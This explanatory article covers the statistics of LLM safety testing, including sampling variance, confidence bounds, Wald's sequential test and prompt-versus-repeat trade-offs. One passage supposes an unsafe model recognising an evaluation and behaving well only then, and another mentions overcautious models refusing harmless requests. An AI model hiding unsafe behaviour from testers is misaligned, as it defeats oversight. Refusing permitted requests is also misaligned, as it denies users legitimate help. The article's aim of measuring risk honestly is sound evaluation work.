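# How many trials it takes to call a language model robust in safety testing

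## What a robustness verdict claims, and why one run cannot settle it

Safety testing of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists largely of giving the model requests it should refuse and scoring its responses. Testers then tend to reduce the scores to a verdict that the model is or isn't robust. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "robustness" to mean a model's ability to stay safe despite adversarial inputs, which are written to make it misbehave. Testers can also call a model robust after trying only plain harmful requests. In both cases, the verdict often rests on very few runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, describes one run per prompt as the standard practice in safety benchmarks.

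Suppose a tester sends a model the same harmful request five times, each time in a new conversation. The model refuses four times and complies once. Is it robust?

Four of the five runs were refusals, so someone who stopped after one run would probably have called the model robust, unless that run happened to be the exception. Larsen's data contain real prompts with similarly mixed results. One request for a copyrighted passage, run 20 times across several settings, drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, so neither "the model refuses this" nor "the model complies with this" is an accurate description.

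### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text.

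The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy customer-support agent with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

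| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for details | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 26% | 21% | 8% |

The scores are the same in every row. At temperature 1, the model still draws something other than the highest-scoring step more than a third of the time. If the four steps were replaced with the opening words of a refusal and the opening words of an answer, the same arithmetic would produce a model that refuses on most runs and complies on some. A single early draw can matter a great deal, because the model computes every later probability from text that includes the drawn token.

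The "random" numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by its starting number, the seed. The same seed, model, prompt, software and hardware produce the same reply, so seeds are useful for replaying a result. But five runs on one seed are ideally five copies of one draw, so they don't show whether the result is typical. Commercial services don't fully reproduce replies even when the seed is fixed. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) quotes OpenAI as offering only "(mostly) consistent output" from its seed setting.

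A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. At that setting, the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, a method called greedy decoding, which in theory gives one reply per prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

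He traces this to server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different scores, which can swap two nearly tied tokens. With software that fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the software ran more slowly (42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate timing test with a smaller model).

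This numerical noise is a smaller problem than the random draw. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it matters for tokens with a probability between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1, so it probably affects mainly requests where the model is close to evenly split between refusing and complying. Much of the noise also changes the wording of a reply without changing the verdict. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), between 12% and 58% of greedy replies repeated exactly from run to run, but the refusal verdict flipped in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

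The more serious objection to testing at temperature zero is that users mostly don't get the model at that setting. Beyer and colleagues call this setup, greedy decoding, the dominant one in robustness research. They argue that it makes models look too safe, because a model that passes under greedy decoding can still produce harmful text a significant fraction of the time when it samples its words the way a real chatbot does.

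Outside testers of several recent commercial models cannot reduce the randomness of outputs by lowering the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if the temperature is set to anything other than the default. Pozo Ramos's October 2026 glossary entry on Real Python, *temperature*, gives that default as 1.0 and says the rule applies to every Anthropic model released after Opus 4.6. Programmers in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reported a similar error from GPT-5. Even where testers can set the temperature to zero, identical inputs may still produce different outputs, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

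So a robustness test should measure a failure rate, which is the long-run share of runs that end in unsafe behaviour under stated conditions. The probabilities behind that rate can be quite stable for a given prompt, model version and settings, but a single run is only one draw from them.

### Three claims behind one word

"Robust" can mean that a model never fails, that it fails less often than a stated limit, such as one run in a hundred, or that it fails less often than another model. People switch between these claims without noticing, even though the claims need very different evidence.

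No amount of sampling can establish that a model never fails. If a model fails once in a million runs, a tester who does 1,000 runs will see no failures 99.9% of the time, and a larger test can miss a rarer failure in the same way. Softmax also gives every token a probability above zero, so at any temperature above zero, every possible reply, including harmful ones, has some chance of appearing, however small. The exceptions are systems whose operators exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, as many do, or put a separate filter around the model. Taken literally, "never fails" is probably false of most models, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

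One confirmed failure refutes the claim that a model never fails, no matter how many times the model refuses afterward. The failure has to be confirmed because whoever scores the replies can be wrong. A single failure doesn't show how often the model fails. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about published attacks, noting that a successful example demonstrates a weakness but doesn't show how consistently the attack works.

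The researchers also put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, in their original wording. None produced a failure in the baseline test. When the researchers collected 100 replies to each request at temperature 0.8, an AI judge counted 25 of the 50 requests as failures. Some of those may be scoring mistakes, since the replies included incoherent and unrelated text and the judge had 100 chances per request to raise a false alarm. Even allowing for many such mistakes, a refusal was poor evidence of how the model would respond to the same request again.

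The claim that a model stays under a limit is one that testing can support, but only if somebody names the limit. It also has to be clear what the limit applies to. Suppose a request fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one failure within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, so 90 attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time, although the model has not changed. A limit of 1% per run may be fine for a user who asks once by accident but useless against someone who keeps trying all afternoon. For much the same reason, Beyer and colleagues insist that researchers keep single-trial and many-trial results separate.

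Small tests are unreliable for comparing models, even though a comparison doesn't require anyone to choose a limit. Suppose model A fails 10% of the time and model B fails 20% of the time, and a tester runs each of them five times. A will show fewer failures than B in only 49% of such tests. The two will tie in 34%, and B will show fewer failures in the remaining 17%.

### Trials, decision rules and two ways to be wrong

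A trial is one fresh run of a test, in which the tester gives the model a prompt or scenario and scores the result. Asking the same question five times in one conversation doesn't make five trials, because the model's earlier replies are part of the input for its later ones.

A failure is a trial in which the model does something the testers have decided to count as unsafe. In Larsen's data, 20 runs of one request for harmful instructions produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. The model failed 40% of the time if only full answers count as failures, and 85% of the time if partial answers count too.

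A decision rule, such as "robust if no failure in five trials", turns trial results into a verdict. Single-run testing also uses a decision rule, though an unstated one. The verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false robust verdict calls a model robust when its failure rate is above the limit, and a false non-robust verdict calls it non-robust when its rate is within the limit. Larsen notes that single-run testing risks both, giving false reassurance or penalising a model unfairly depending on the seed.

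Now apply the five-trial rule to a model that fails 10% of the time. It gets through each trial with probability 0.9, so it gets through all five with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

The model passes 59% of the time, and with a single trial it would pass 90% of the time. Whether a pass is an error depends on the limit, which is the highest failure rate the tester will accept. If the limit is 1%, the model's failure rate is ten times the limit, and the 59% of tests it passes give a false robust verdict. If the limit is 20%, the model is well within it, and the 41% of tests it fails give a false non-robust verdict. The limit therefore determines which kind of error the rule produces, but many testers never write it down.

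Changing the cut-off doesn't fix the five-trial test. If the tester allows one failure, a model that fails 10% of the time passes 92% of the time. That is better than allowing no failures if the limit is 20%, but much worse if the limit is 1%. Allowing no failures doesn't separate models well either. A model that fails 1% of the time then passes 95% of the time, and one that fails 5% of the time still passes 77% of the time. Five trials are too few to tell those two models apart reliably under any cut-off.

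A third verdict, undetermined, is therefore needed for results that don't show whether the failure rate is above or below the limit. The model from the opening case, with four refusals and one compliance, mostly belongs there. The result does show that the model can fail, assuming the tester scored the one bad reply correctly, but not whether it fails less than 10% of the time. A model that fails 2% of the time will produce exactly one failure in five trials in about 9% of tests, and a model that fails half the time will do so in about 16%. Confidence bounds are the standard way to put limits on the range of plausible failure rates. The result also doesn't show whether the model is safer than a competitor, because nobody has tested the competitor.

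### Who relies on the verdict

Developers use these verdicts to decide whether to release a model. If a model wrongly judged robust fails on one in a thousand requests of the kind tested, a million such requests will produce about a thousand failures. A false non-robust verdict delays the release or leads developers to train the model to refuse more, which can make it refuse harmless requests too. Beyer and colleagues describe this trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. They cite a test question about how to stab a balloon to make it pop, which an overcautious model may mistake for a question about violence.

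A regulator who relies on a false robust verdict lets through a product that breaks the rule. A regulator can also make the opposite mistake and act against a company because of one failure in five trials. If the product's true failure rate is 10%, the company can rerun the five trials and has a 59% chance of seeing no failures. Neither result is strong evidence of whether the product meets the limit, but the regulator has to defend the order.

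A single captured failure is enough for a journalist to report that a model did something once. Saying that the model does it in general is a claim about a rate, so the story needs to include the number of attempts, especially if the reporter kept trying until the model failed. A reporter who tries a chatbot five times and declares it safe is also generalizing from too little evidence, though that story probably attracts fewer complaints.

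Consumer groups mostly compare products, so they face the same problem as in the example of models A and B. If a group ranks models on five trials each, parents or schools can end up choosing the worse product, and the maker of the better one can lose sales it deserved. The group may never find out unless somebody repeats the test.

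## How many trials a verdict needs in theory

The chance of passing the five-trial test, 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, is one case of a general formula. If trials are independent, so that one outcome has no effect on the others, a model with failure rate p gets through n of them without failing with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

This formula gives the chance of a clean result for a known failure rate, but testers need to estimate the failure rate from the result.

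### What a clean run rules out

Suppose ten trials produce no failures. A model that fails half the time would manage this in about one test in a thousand, so the model almost certainly isn't that bad. A model that fails 20% of the time would manage it in 11% of tests, which is too often to dismiss. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

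p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper confidence bound at 95%. It is one-sided, meaning that it limits the rate only from above.

| Trials, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Shortcut: 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 2,995 | 0.100% | 0.100% |

After three trials without a failure, a tester still can't rule out with 95% confidence that the model fails more than half the time. Showing at the same confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

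The shortcut in the last column is the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the equation above becomes np ≈ 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons remember the rule when a published complication rate is zero and the sample is above 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk above 5%, but not a risk of 3%.

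The "95%" means that if a tester calculates bounds this way in many tests, at least 95% of the bounds will be no lower than the true rate. This particular model's true rate doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being under its bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

Bounds also don't combine well. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several worst-case figures makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5%. Suppose a tester runs 59 clean trials in each of five categories of harmful request. The bound in each category is about 5%, so the average of the five bounds is also about 5%. But pooling all 295 clean trials gives a bound of about 1% on the average rate across the categories.

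### Allowing for failures

Once there are failures, the tester needs the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound. With k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur just 5% of the time:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to place i failures among n trials. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the formula for a clean run. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the bound in *CORE-RL* to decide whether to accept control software that a vendor supplies without disclosing its inner workings. They give the solution as the 95% point of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which any statistics package can compute.

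A lower bound is defined the same way, as the failure rate at which k or more failures would occur 5% of the time. For a model that refuses four times and complies once, the lower bound is 1% and the upper bound is 66%, a range that includes nearly every rate people would argue about.

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest trials to show that a model's failure rate is below a limit, but models that meet the limit often fail at least once. A tester can allow for this by planning a longer test that permits one or two failures.

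| Failures allowed | Trials to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% | Chance that a model failing 1% of the time passes the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

The last column is easy to overlook. A model that fails 1% of the time is well within a 5% limit, but almost half the time it will fail at least once in 59 trials, and the tester then can't call it robust even though it is. The tester also has to choose the row before running any trials.

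### A rule with three verdicts

Under a decision rule with two limits, the tester calls a model robust if the upper bound on the model's failure rate is below 5%, non-robust if the lower bound is above 20%, and undetermined otherwise. The gap between the limits is deliberate, because a model that fails 12% of the time should be called neither robust nor non-robust.

Under this rule, five or more failures in ten trials are enough to call a model non-robust, because a model with a 20% failure rate would fail that often in only 3.3% of tests. Four failures aren't enough, because such a model would fail four or more times in 12% of tests. Ten trials are too few to call a model robust, since even ten without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

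Ten trials are also too few to reliably show that a model is not robust. A model that fails 30% of the time, well over the upper limit, gets a non-robust verdict in only 15% of ten-trial tests. Even a model that fails half the time gets an "undetermined" verdict in 38% of them.

With 100 trials, the tester can call the model robust after zero or one failure and non-robust after 28 or more. Anything from 2 to 27 failures is undetermined, which is a wide range for a test most people would consider large. The model with the 30% failure rate is now correctly called non-robust 70% of the time. A model that fails 1% of the time is called robust in 74% of tests, and one that fails 2% of the time in only 40%.

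A firm non-robust verdict needs as few as two trials if the model fails both, because a model with a 20% failure rate would do so only 4% of the time. A firm robust verdict needs at least 59 trials.

### Stopping early with Wald's test

A test with a fixed number of trials wastes some of them when the answer is obvious early. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a way to check the evidence after every trial and stop as soon as it is strong enough. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald (1945) explained that the investigator chooses two values of the rate and the risk of a wrong decision at each.

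For example, the two failure rates might be 5% and 20%, with a 5% risk of error at each. After every trial, the tester updates a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the results so far if the failure rate is 20%, divided by their probability if it is 5%. The ratio starts at 1. A trial without a failure multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and a failure multiplies it by 0.20/0.05, or 4. The tester stops and calls the model non-robust when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and robust when it falls to 1/19.

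Three failures in a row end the test because they raise the ratio to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, while two raise it only to 16. A model passes after 18 clean trials in a row, which bring the ratio down to 0.045, just under 1/19. Each failure cancels about eight clean trials, so a model that fails once needs 27 trials in total to pass, and one that fails twice needs 36.

A fixed-length test with the same two risks takes 50 trials and allows up to five failures. Wald's test takes roughly 30 trials on average if the true failure rate is 5%, and fewer if it is 20%. It takes longest for models with rates in between, because their results keep shifting between favoring 5% and favoring 20%.

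Engineers have used the method for decades. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), from the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, works through a similar case, in which a type of device has a failure probability of either about 10% or about 18%. Even with a 12.8% risk of error each way, the test can't approve the device type until at least 20 devices have been tested, and it can do so that early only if all 20 survive. The two rates are closer together than 5% and 20%, so each trial provides less evidence about which one is true.

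A model that passes Wald's test after 18 clean trials has results that fit a 5% failure rate much better than a 20% rate. The test also limits how often a model with a 20% rate will pass. But the exact upper bound on the failure rate after 18 clean trials is still 15%, so a pass doesn't show that the model fails less than 5% of the time, and the verdict would be undetermined under the rule with three verdicts. A model that fails 11% of the time has a roughly even chance of passing or failing Wald's test.

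### Why stopping when the result looks good is invalid

Suppose a tester plans 59 trials and sees one failure. The table of allowed failures gives 93 trials for that case, so the tester runs 34 more. After a second failure, the tester extends the test to 124 trials, and after a third, to 153, where the exact bound permits three failures. Each of these tests is valid if the tester chose it in advance, but not if the tester moves from one to the next after seeing failures.

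A model that fails exactly 5% of the time, so that "below 5%" is false, has a 4.8% chance of passing at 59 trials. If the tester can extend the test to 93 trials, the model's total chance of passing rises to 7.5%. By 153 trials it is 10.6%, more than double the stated risk of a wrong pass, and it keeps rising if the tester keeps going.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that an ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed only if the number of questions is fixed beforehand. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, note the same limitation for two common bounds in software testing. A confidence sequence avoids this limitation. It is a series of intervals built so that the chance of any of them ever missing the true value is at most 5%, which lets the tester check the results after every trial and stop at any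 point.

This flexibility can require many more trials. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to certify that a model's violation rate on a prompt is within a limit or above it. By its formula, a tester would need about 1,220 trials without a violation to certify a rate below 5%, compared with 59 in a fixed test. The formula is general-purpose and doesn't account for results varying less when failures are rare.

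A likelihood ratio needs far fewer trials here. Suppose the tester compares a failure rate of 1% with a rate of 5%. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio in favour of 1% by 0.99/0.95, and each failure divides it by 5. If the true rate is 5% or higher, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, however long the test runs. The ratio reaches 20 after 73 clean trials in a row, and each failure adds about 39 more. In the best case, this is 14 more trials than a test that can't continue after a failure, which seems reasonable.

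### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

A confidence bound gives the rates that remain possible. Someone deciding whether to release a model may also want to know how much the result should shift their opinion. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with the same kind of likelihood ratio as Wald's test. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.) The comparison is between a risky failure rate p and an acceptable one, which Kaur usually sets at half of p. After n clean trials, the ratio is

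[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the risky rate is 1%, a clean AdvBench result gives a ratio of 0.073, so even odds become about 14 to 1 in favour of the safer rate. If the risky rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the odds are only 1.3 to 1, so a clean result provides very little evidence about failures this rare.

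The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who therefore needs a ratio of 1/100. It takes 915 clean trials if the risky rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur also tabulates the probability of false certification, the chance that a model with a given failure rate produces a clean result anyway:

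| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Seven of the eight are big enough to keep false certification under 5% for a failure rate of 1%, but none is big enough for a failure rate of 0.1%.

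Kaur's most surprising result is that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a failure. With 520 trials, this happens when the risky rate is above about 0.13%. But above about 0.27%, as Kaur acknowledges, a single failure also favours the safer rate. At a risky rate of 1%, for example, a model should fail about five times in 520 trials, so a single failure is evidence of safety, and Kaur calculates that a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence. A clean run therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the risky rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. At 0.2%, a clean run shifts the odds by a factor of 1.7 towards safety, and one failure shifts them by a factor of 1.2 towards risk.

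None of this applies to the claim that a model never produces a particular harmful output. One confirmed failure disproves that claim, but no number of trials without a failure can prove it.

### Rates that no feasible test can certify

Suppose 100,000 trials is the most that anyone can run. Kaur calculates that if the risky rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean trials would shift the odds by less than a factor of two.

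The figure depends partly on the choice of half the risky rate as the acceptable one. Using a model that never fails as the comparison instead moves the boundary to about 1 in 144,000, which hardly changes the conclusion. Testing can still give an upper bound on the failure rate, which is 0.003% after 100,000 trials without a failure. But a million requests at that rate would produce 30 failures, which is far too many for some kinds of harm. Kaur doesn't claim that any specific danger falls in this range, because the base rates are contested and mostly unmeasured. For any category that does, Kaur advises relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger test sets.

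Designing a better test can help when running more trials can't. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the odds shift by a factor of nine towards safety. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to shift them as far if the risky rate is 0.1%. The campaign must also succeed much less often against safe models than unsafe ones. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To measure both rates, testers have to try their methods on models they already know to be unsafe and on acceptable ones.

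For ordinary software, Ray and Thakkar combine random testing with logical proofs that cover whole regions of a program's inputs, so they only have to sample the rest. On programs with rare, concentrated failures, this took up to 100 times fewer runs than sampling alone. The reduction probably doesn't carry over to language models, because the method follows explicit branches in a program's code, and a language model's refusals don't come from such branches.

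### Whether the trials are really independent

Every calculation so far assumes independent trials, as do Kaur's theorems about what a test can certify. Quality control has long made the same assumption. BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a standard for pass/fail inspection of manufactured goods, states that its plans assume defects occur "randomly and with statistical independence".

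The assumption is still safe to use when some prompts are much harder to refuse than others. If the tester draws a new prompt at random from a large pool for each trial, the outcomes are still independent and p is the average failure rate over the pool. If the tester runs a fixed list once through, the differences between prompts make the bound slightly conservative. For example, two prompts with failure rates of 0% and 20% produce no failures 80% of the time, while two prompts at 10% each produce none 81% of the time.

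A test is more likely to miss failures when its trials share a cause, as repeated runs of the same request do. Suppose one request in a hundred always fails and the rest never do. A test of 300 different requests will miss the failures 5% of the time. A test of 30 requests run ten times each also has 300 trials, but it will miss them 74% of the time. Kaur shows that any such clustering makes a miss more likely.

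The worst shared cause is the model recognising the test. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that an unsafe model works out from the setup that it is being evaluated and behaves well throughout. It will produce a clean result at least 10% of the time, whether the tester runs a hundred trials or a million, so a clean result can never raise the odds that the model is safe by more than a factor of ten. Kaur makes the same argument in general form. It is probably the most serious limit on the table above, where the chance of false certification always falls towards zero as the number of trials increases.

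Testers can remove some of the dependence between trials. GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a fresh random state before every run, so that nothing carries over. For a language model, the equivalent is a new conversation with a new seed and no stored memory. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each to the last reply, has run only one trial, and that a second trial means starting over from the beginning.

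### Comparing two models costs more

A tester needs 299 trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time. To show that one model fails 0.5% of the time and another 1%, Kaur calculates that the tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there.

The number comes from a standard formula for two failure rates p₁ and p₂:

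n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants set the 5% risk and the 80% chance of detection. The number of prompts is large mainly because the denominator is the square of the gap between the models. That gap is only half a percentage point, so its square is 0.000025. If the tester doesn't know in advance which model ought to be safer, the requirement rises to 4,670 prompts per model.

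Public test sets are much smaller than this. In Kaur's simulations, AdvBench had a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 0.5%, and the 2,100-item set had a 59.3% chance. Larger differences take fewer trials to detect. Telling a model that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 20% of the time takes about 155 trials per model, 31 times as many as in a five-trial test.

### Error bars in small samples

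Many evaluations report error bars from a normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. For an observed failure rate f in n trials, the usual 95% interval is

f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n)

If there are no failures, f is zero and the interval has zero width, so ten trials without a failure would imply that the model never fails.

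Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data, where the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0% and 100% and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also performed poorly.

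Safety testing is a harder case than that average suggests, because the failure rates that matter are close to zero. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. When that happens, the interval has zero width and misses the true rate, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in only about 63% of tests.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but works out the uncertainty from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. With a flat prior, k failures in n trials give a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The two-sided 95% intervals for two small tests look like this:

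| Method | No failures in 10 trials | One failure in 5 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −15% to 55% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 4% to 62% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.2% to 28% | 4% to 64% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 31% | 0.5% to 72% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals to Clopper-Pearson, which they consider wider than necessary. GS and colleagues choose Clopper-Pearson because its coverage is at least the stated level for every sample size and true rate. For a robust verdict, GS and colleagues have the better argument. A one-sided 95% Wilson bound drops below 5% after 52 trials without a failure, but a model that fails 5% of the time passes all 52 trials in 6.9% of tests, so the risk of a false robust verdict is higher than the stated 5%.

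The Bayesian method is more useful for comparisons, because it gives the probability that one model is safer than another. Suppose model A has no failures in five trials and model B has one. With flat priors, the probability that A has the lower failure rate is 77%, so ranking A as safer has nearly a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

The choice of prior matters most when there are no failures to outweigh it. After ten clean trials, a flat prior gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 24% on the failure rate. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for testers who don't want to assume much, gives 17%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such conflicts are a reason to base the prior on real knowledge, and warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations. Bowyer and colleagues reply to such proposals that the knowledge is often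 missing or unreliable, and that a subjective prior can introduce bias. In safety testing, the developer usually knows the most about a model and also has the most to gain from a favourable prior.

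## Whether to add prompts or repeat the same ones

A tester who has time for 500 trials can run 500 different prompts once each, 50 prompts ten times each, or anything in between. For estimating how often a model fails across a whole kind of request, 500 different prompts are almost always better, and often much better. But some questions can only be answered with repeats, and extra prompts help much less if they were all written from the same few templates.

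### Two sources of variation

A measured failure rate can be off for two reasons. The tester may have picked prompts that are unusually easy or hard for the model to refuse, or the model may have failed unusually often or rarely on the prompts it got. If a tester draws n prompts at random and runs each one K times, the variance of the measured rate is

Var = between/n + within/(nK)

"Between" is the variance of failure rates across prompts. "Within" is the average of p(1 − p) across prompts, where p is a prompt's failure rate. The square root of Var is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the measured rate. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while repeating the same ones shrinks only the second.

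This split is textbook statistics. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, introduced it to language model evaluation and advises that repeats stop helping once the within/K term is much smaller than the between term. In the paper's example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

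For a safety example, suppose 80% of prompts never fail and the other 20% fail half the time, so the average failure rate is 10%. The two variances are

between = 0.2 × 0.5² − 0.1² = 0.04

within = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

With 50 prompts run ten times each, the variance is 0.04/50 + 0.05/500 = 0.0009, and the standard error is 3.0 percentage points. With 500 prompts run once each, the number of trials is the same, but the variance is 0.04/500 + 0.05/500 = 0.00018, and the standard error is 1.3 points. Running 100 different prompts once each would give the same 3.0-point standard error as the first test with a fifth of the trials.

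The size of the loss depends on how the failures are spread over the prompts. In all three cases below, the average failure rate is 10%:

| How the model fails | Between | Within | Standard error, 50 prompts × 10 runs | Standard error, 500 prompts × 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 10% of the time | 0 | 0.09 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 20% of prompts fail half the time | 0.04 | 0.05 | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
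| 10% of prompts always fail | 0.09 | 0 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |

The last column doesn't change because the between-prompt and within-prompt variances always add up to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For the same number of trials, adding new prompts is therefore never worse than repeating the same ones. The two are equally good only if every prompt fails equally often, which a tester can't know in advance.

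Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run-to-run variance, because that may just move the variance between prompts. If the first word of the reply decides the outcome, a prompt that fails half the time at normal temperature will either always or never fail at temperature zero. In the safety example, if half of the unreliable prompts always fail and the other half never do, the within-prompt variance falls to 0 and the between-prompt variance rises to 0.09. The total is the same, but repeats can no longer reduce any of it. Temperature zero can also hide failures, because a prompt that normally fails 30% of the time would then never fail.

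### How much repeats can buy

However many times a tester repeats the prompts, between/n remains. The largest factor by which repeats can reduce the variance is therefore

1 + within/between

In the safety example, the factor is 2.25. Running fifty prompts once gives a standard error of 4.2 points, and repeating the same fifty indefinitely would lower it to 2.8 points.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this factor on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site that grades solutions automatically. They gave the problems to 16 models in two prompt wordings, with five runs of each, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. Among the 14 models with consistent settings, the factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. The width of a confidence interval scales with the square root of the variance, so unlimited repeats would narrow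 the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The gain is small because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

Zhou and colleagues also tested treating all 495 runs of a model (99 problems, five runs each) as independent. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for conclusions about those 99 problems only. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking could not be told apart.

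The safety example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Treating 50 prompts run ten times each as 500 independent trials gives a standard error of 1.3 points. The correct error is 3.0 points if the claim covers all prompts of that kind, and 1.0 point if it covers only those 50.

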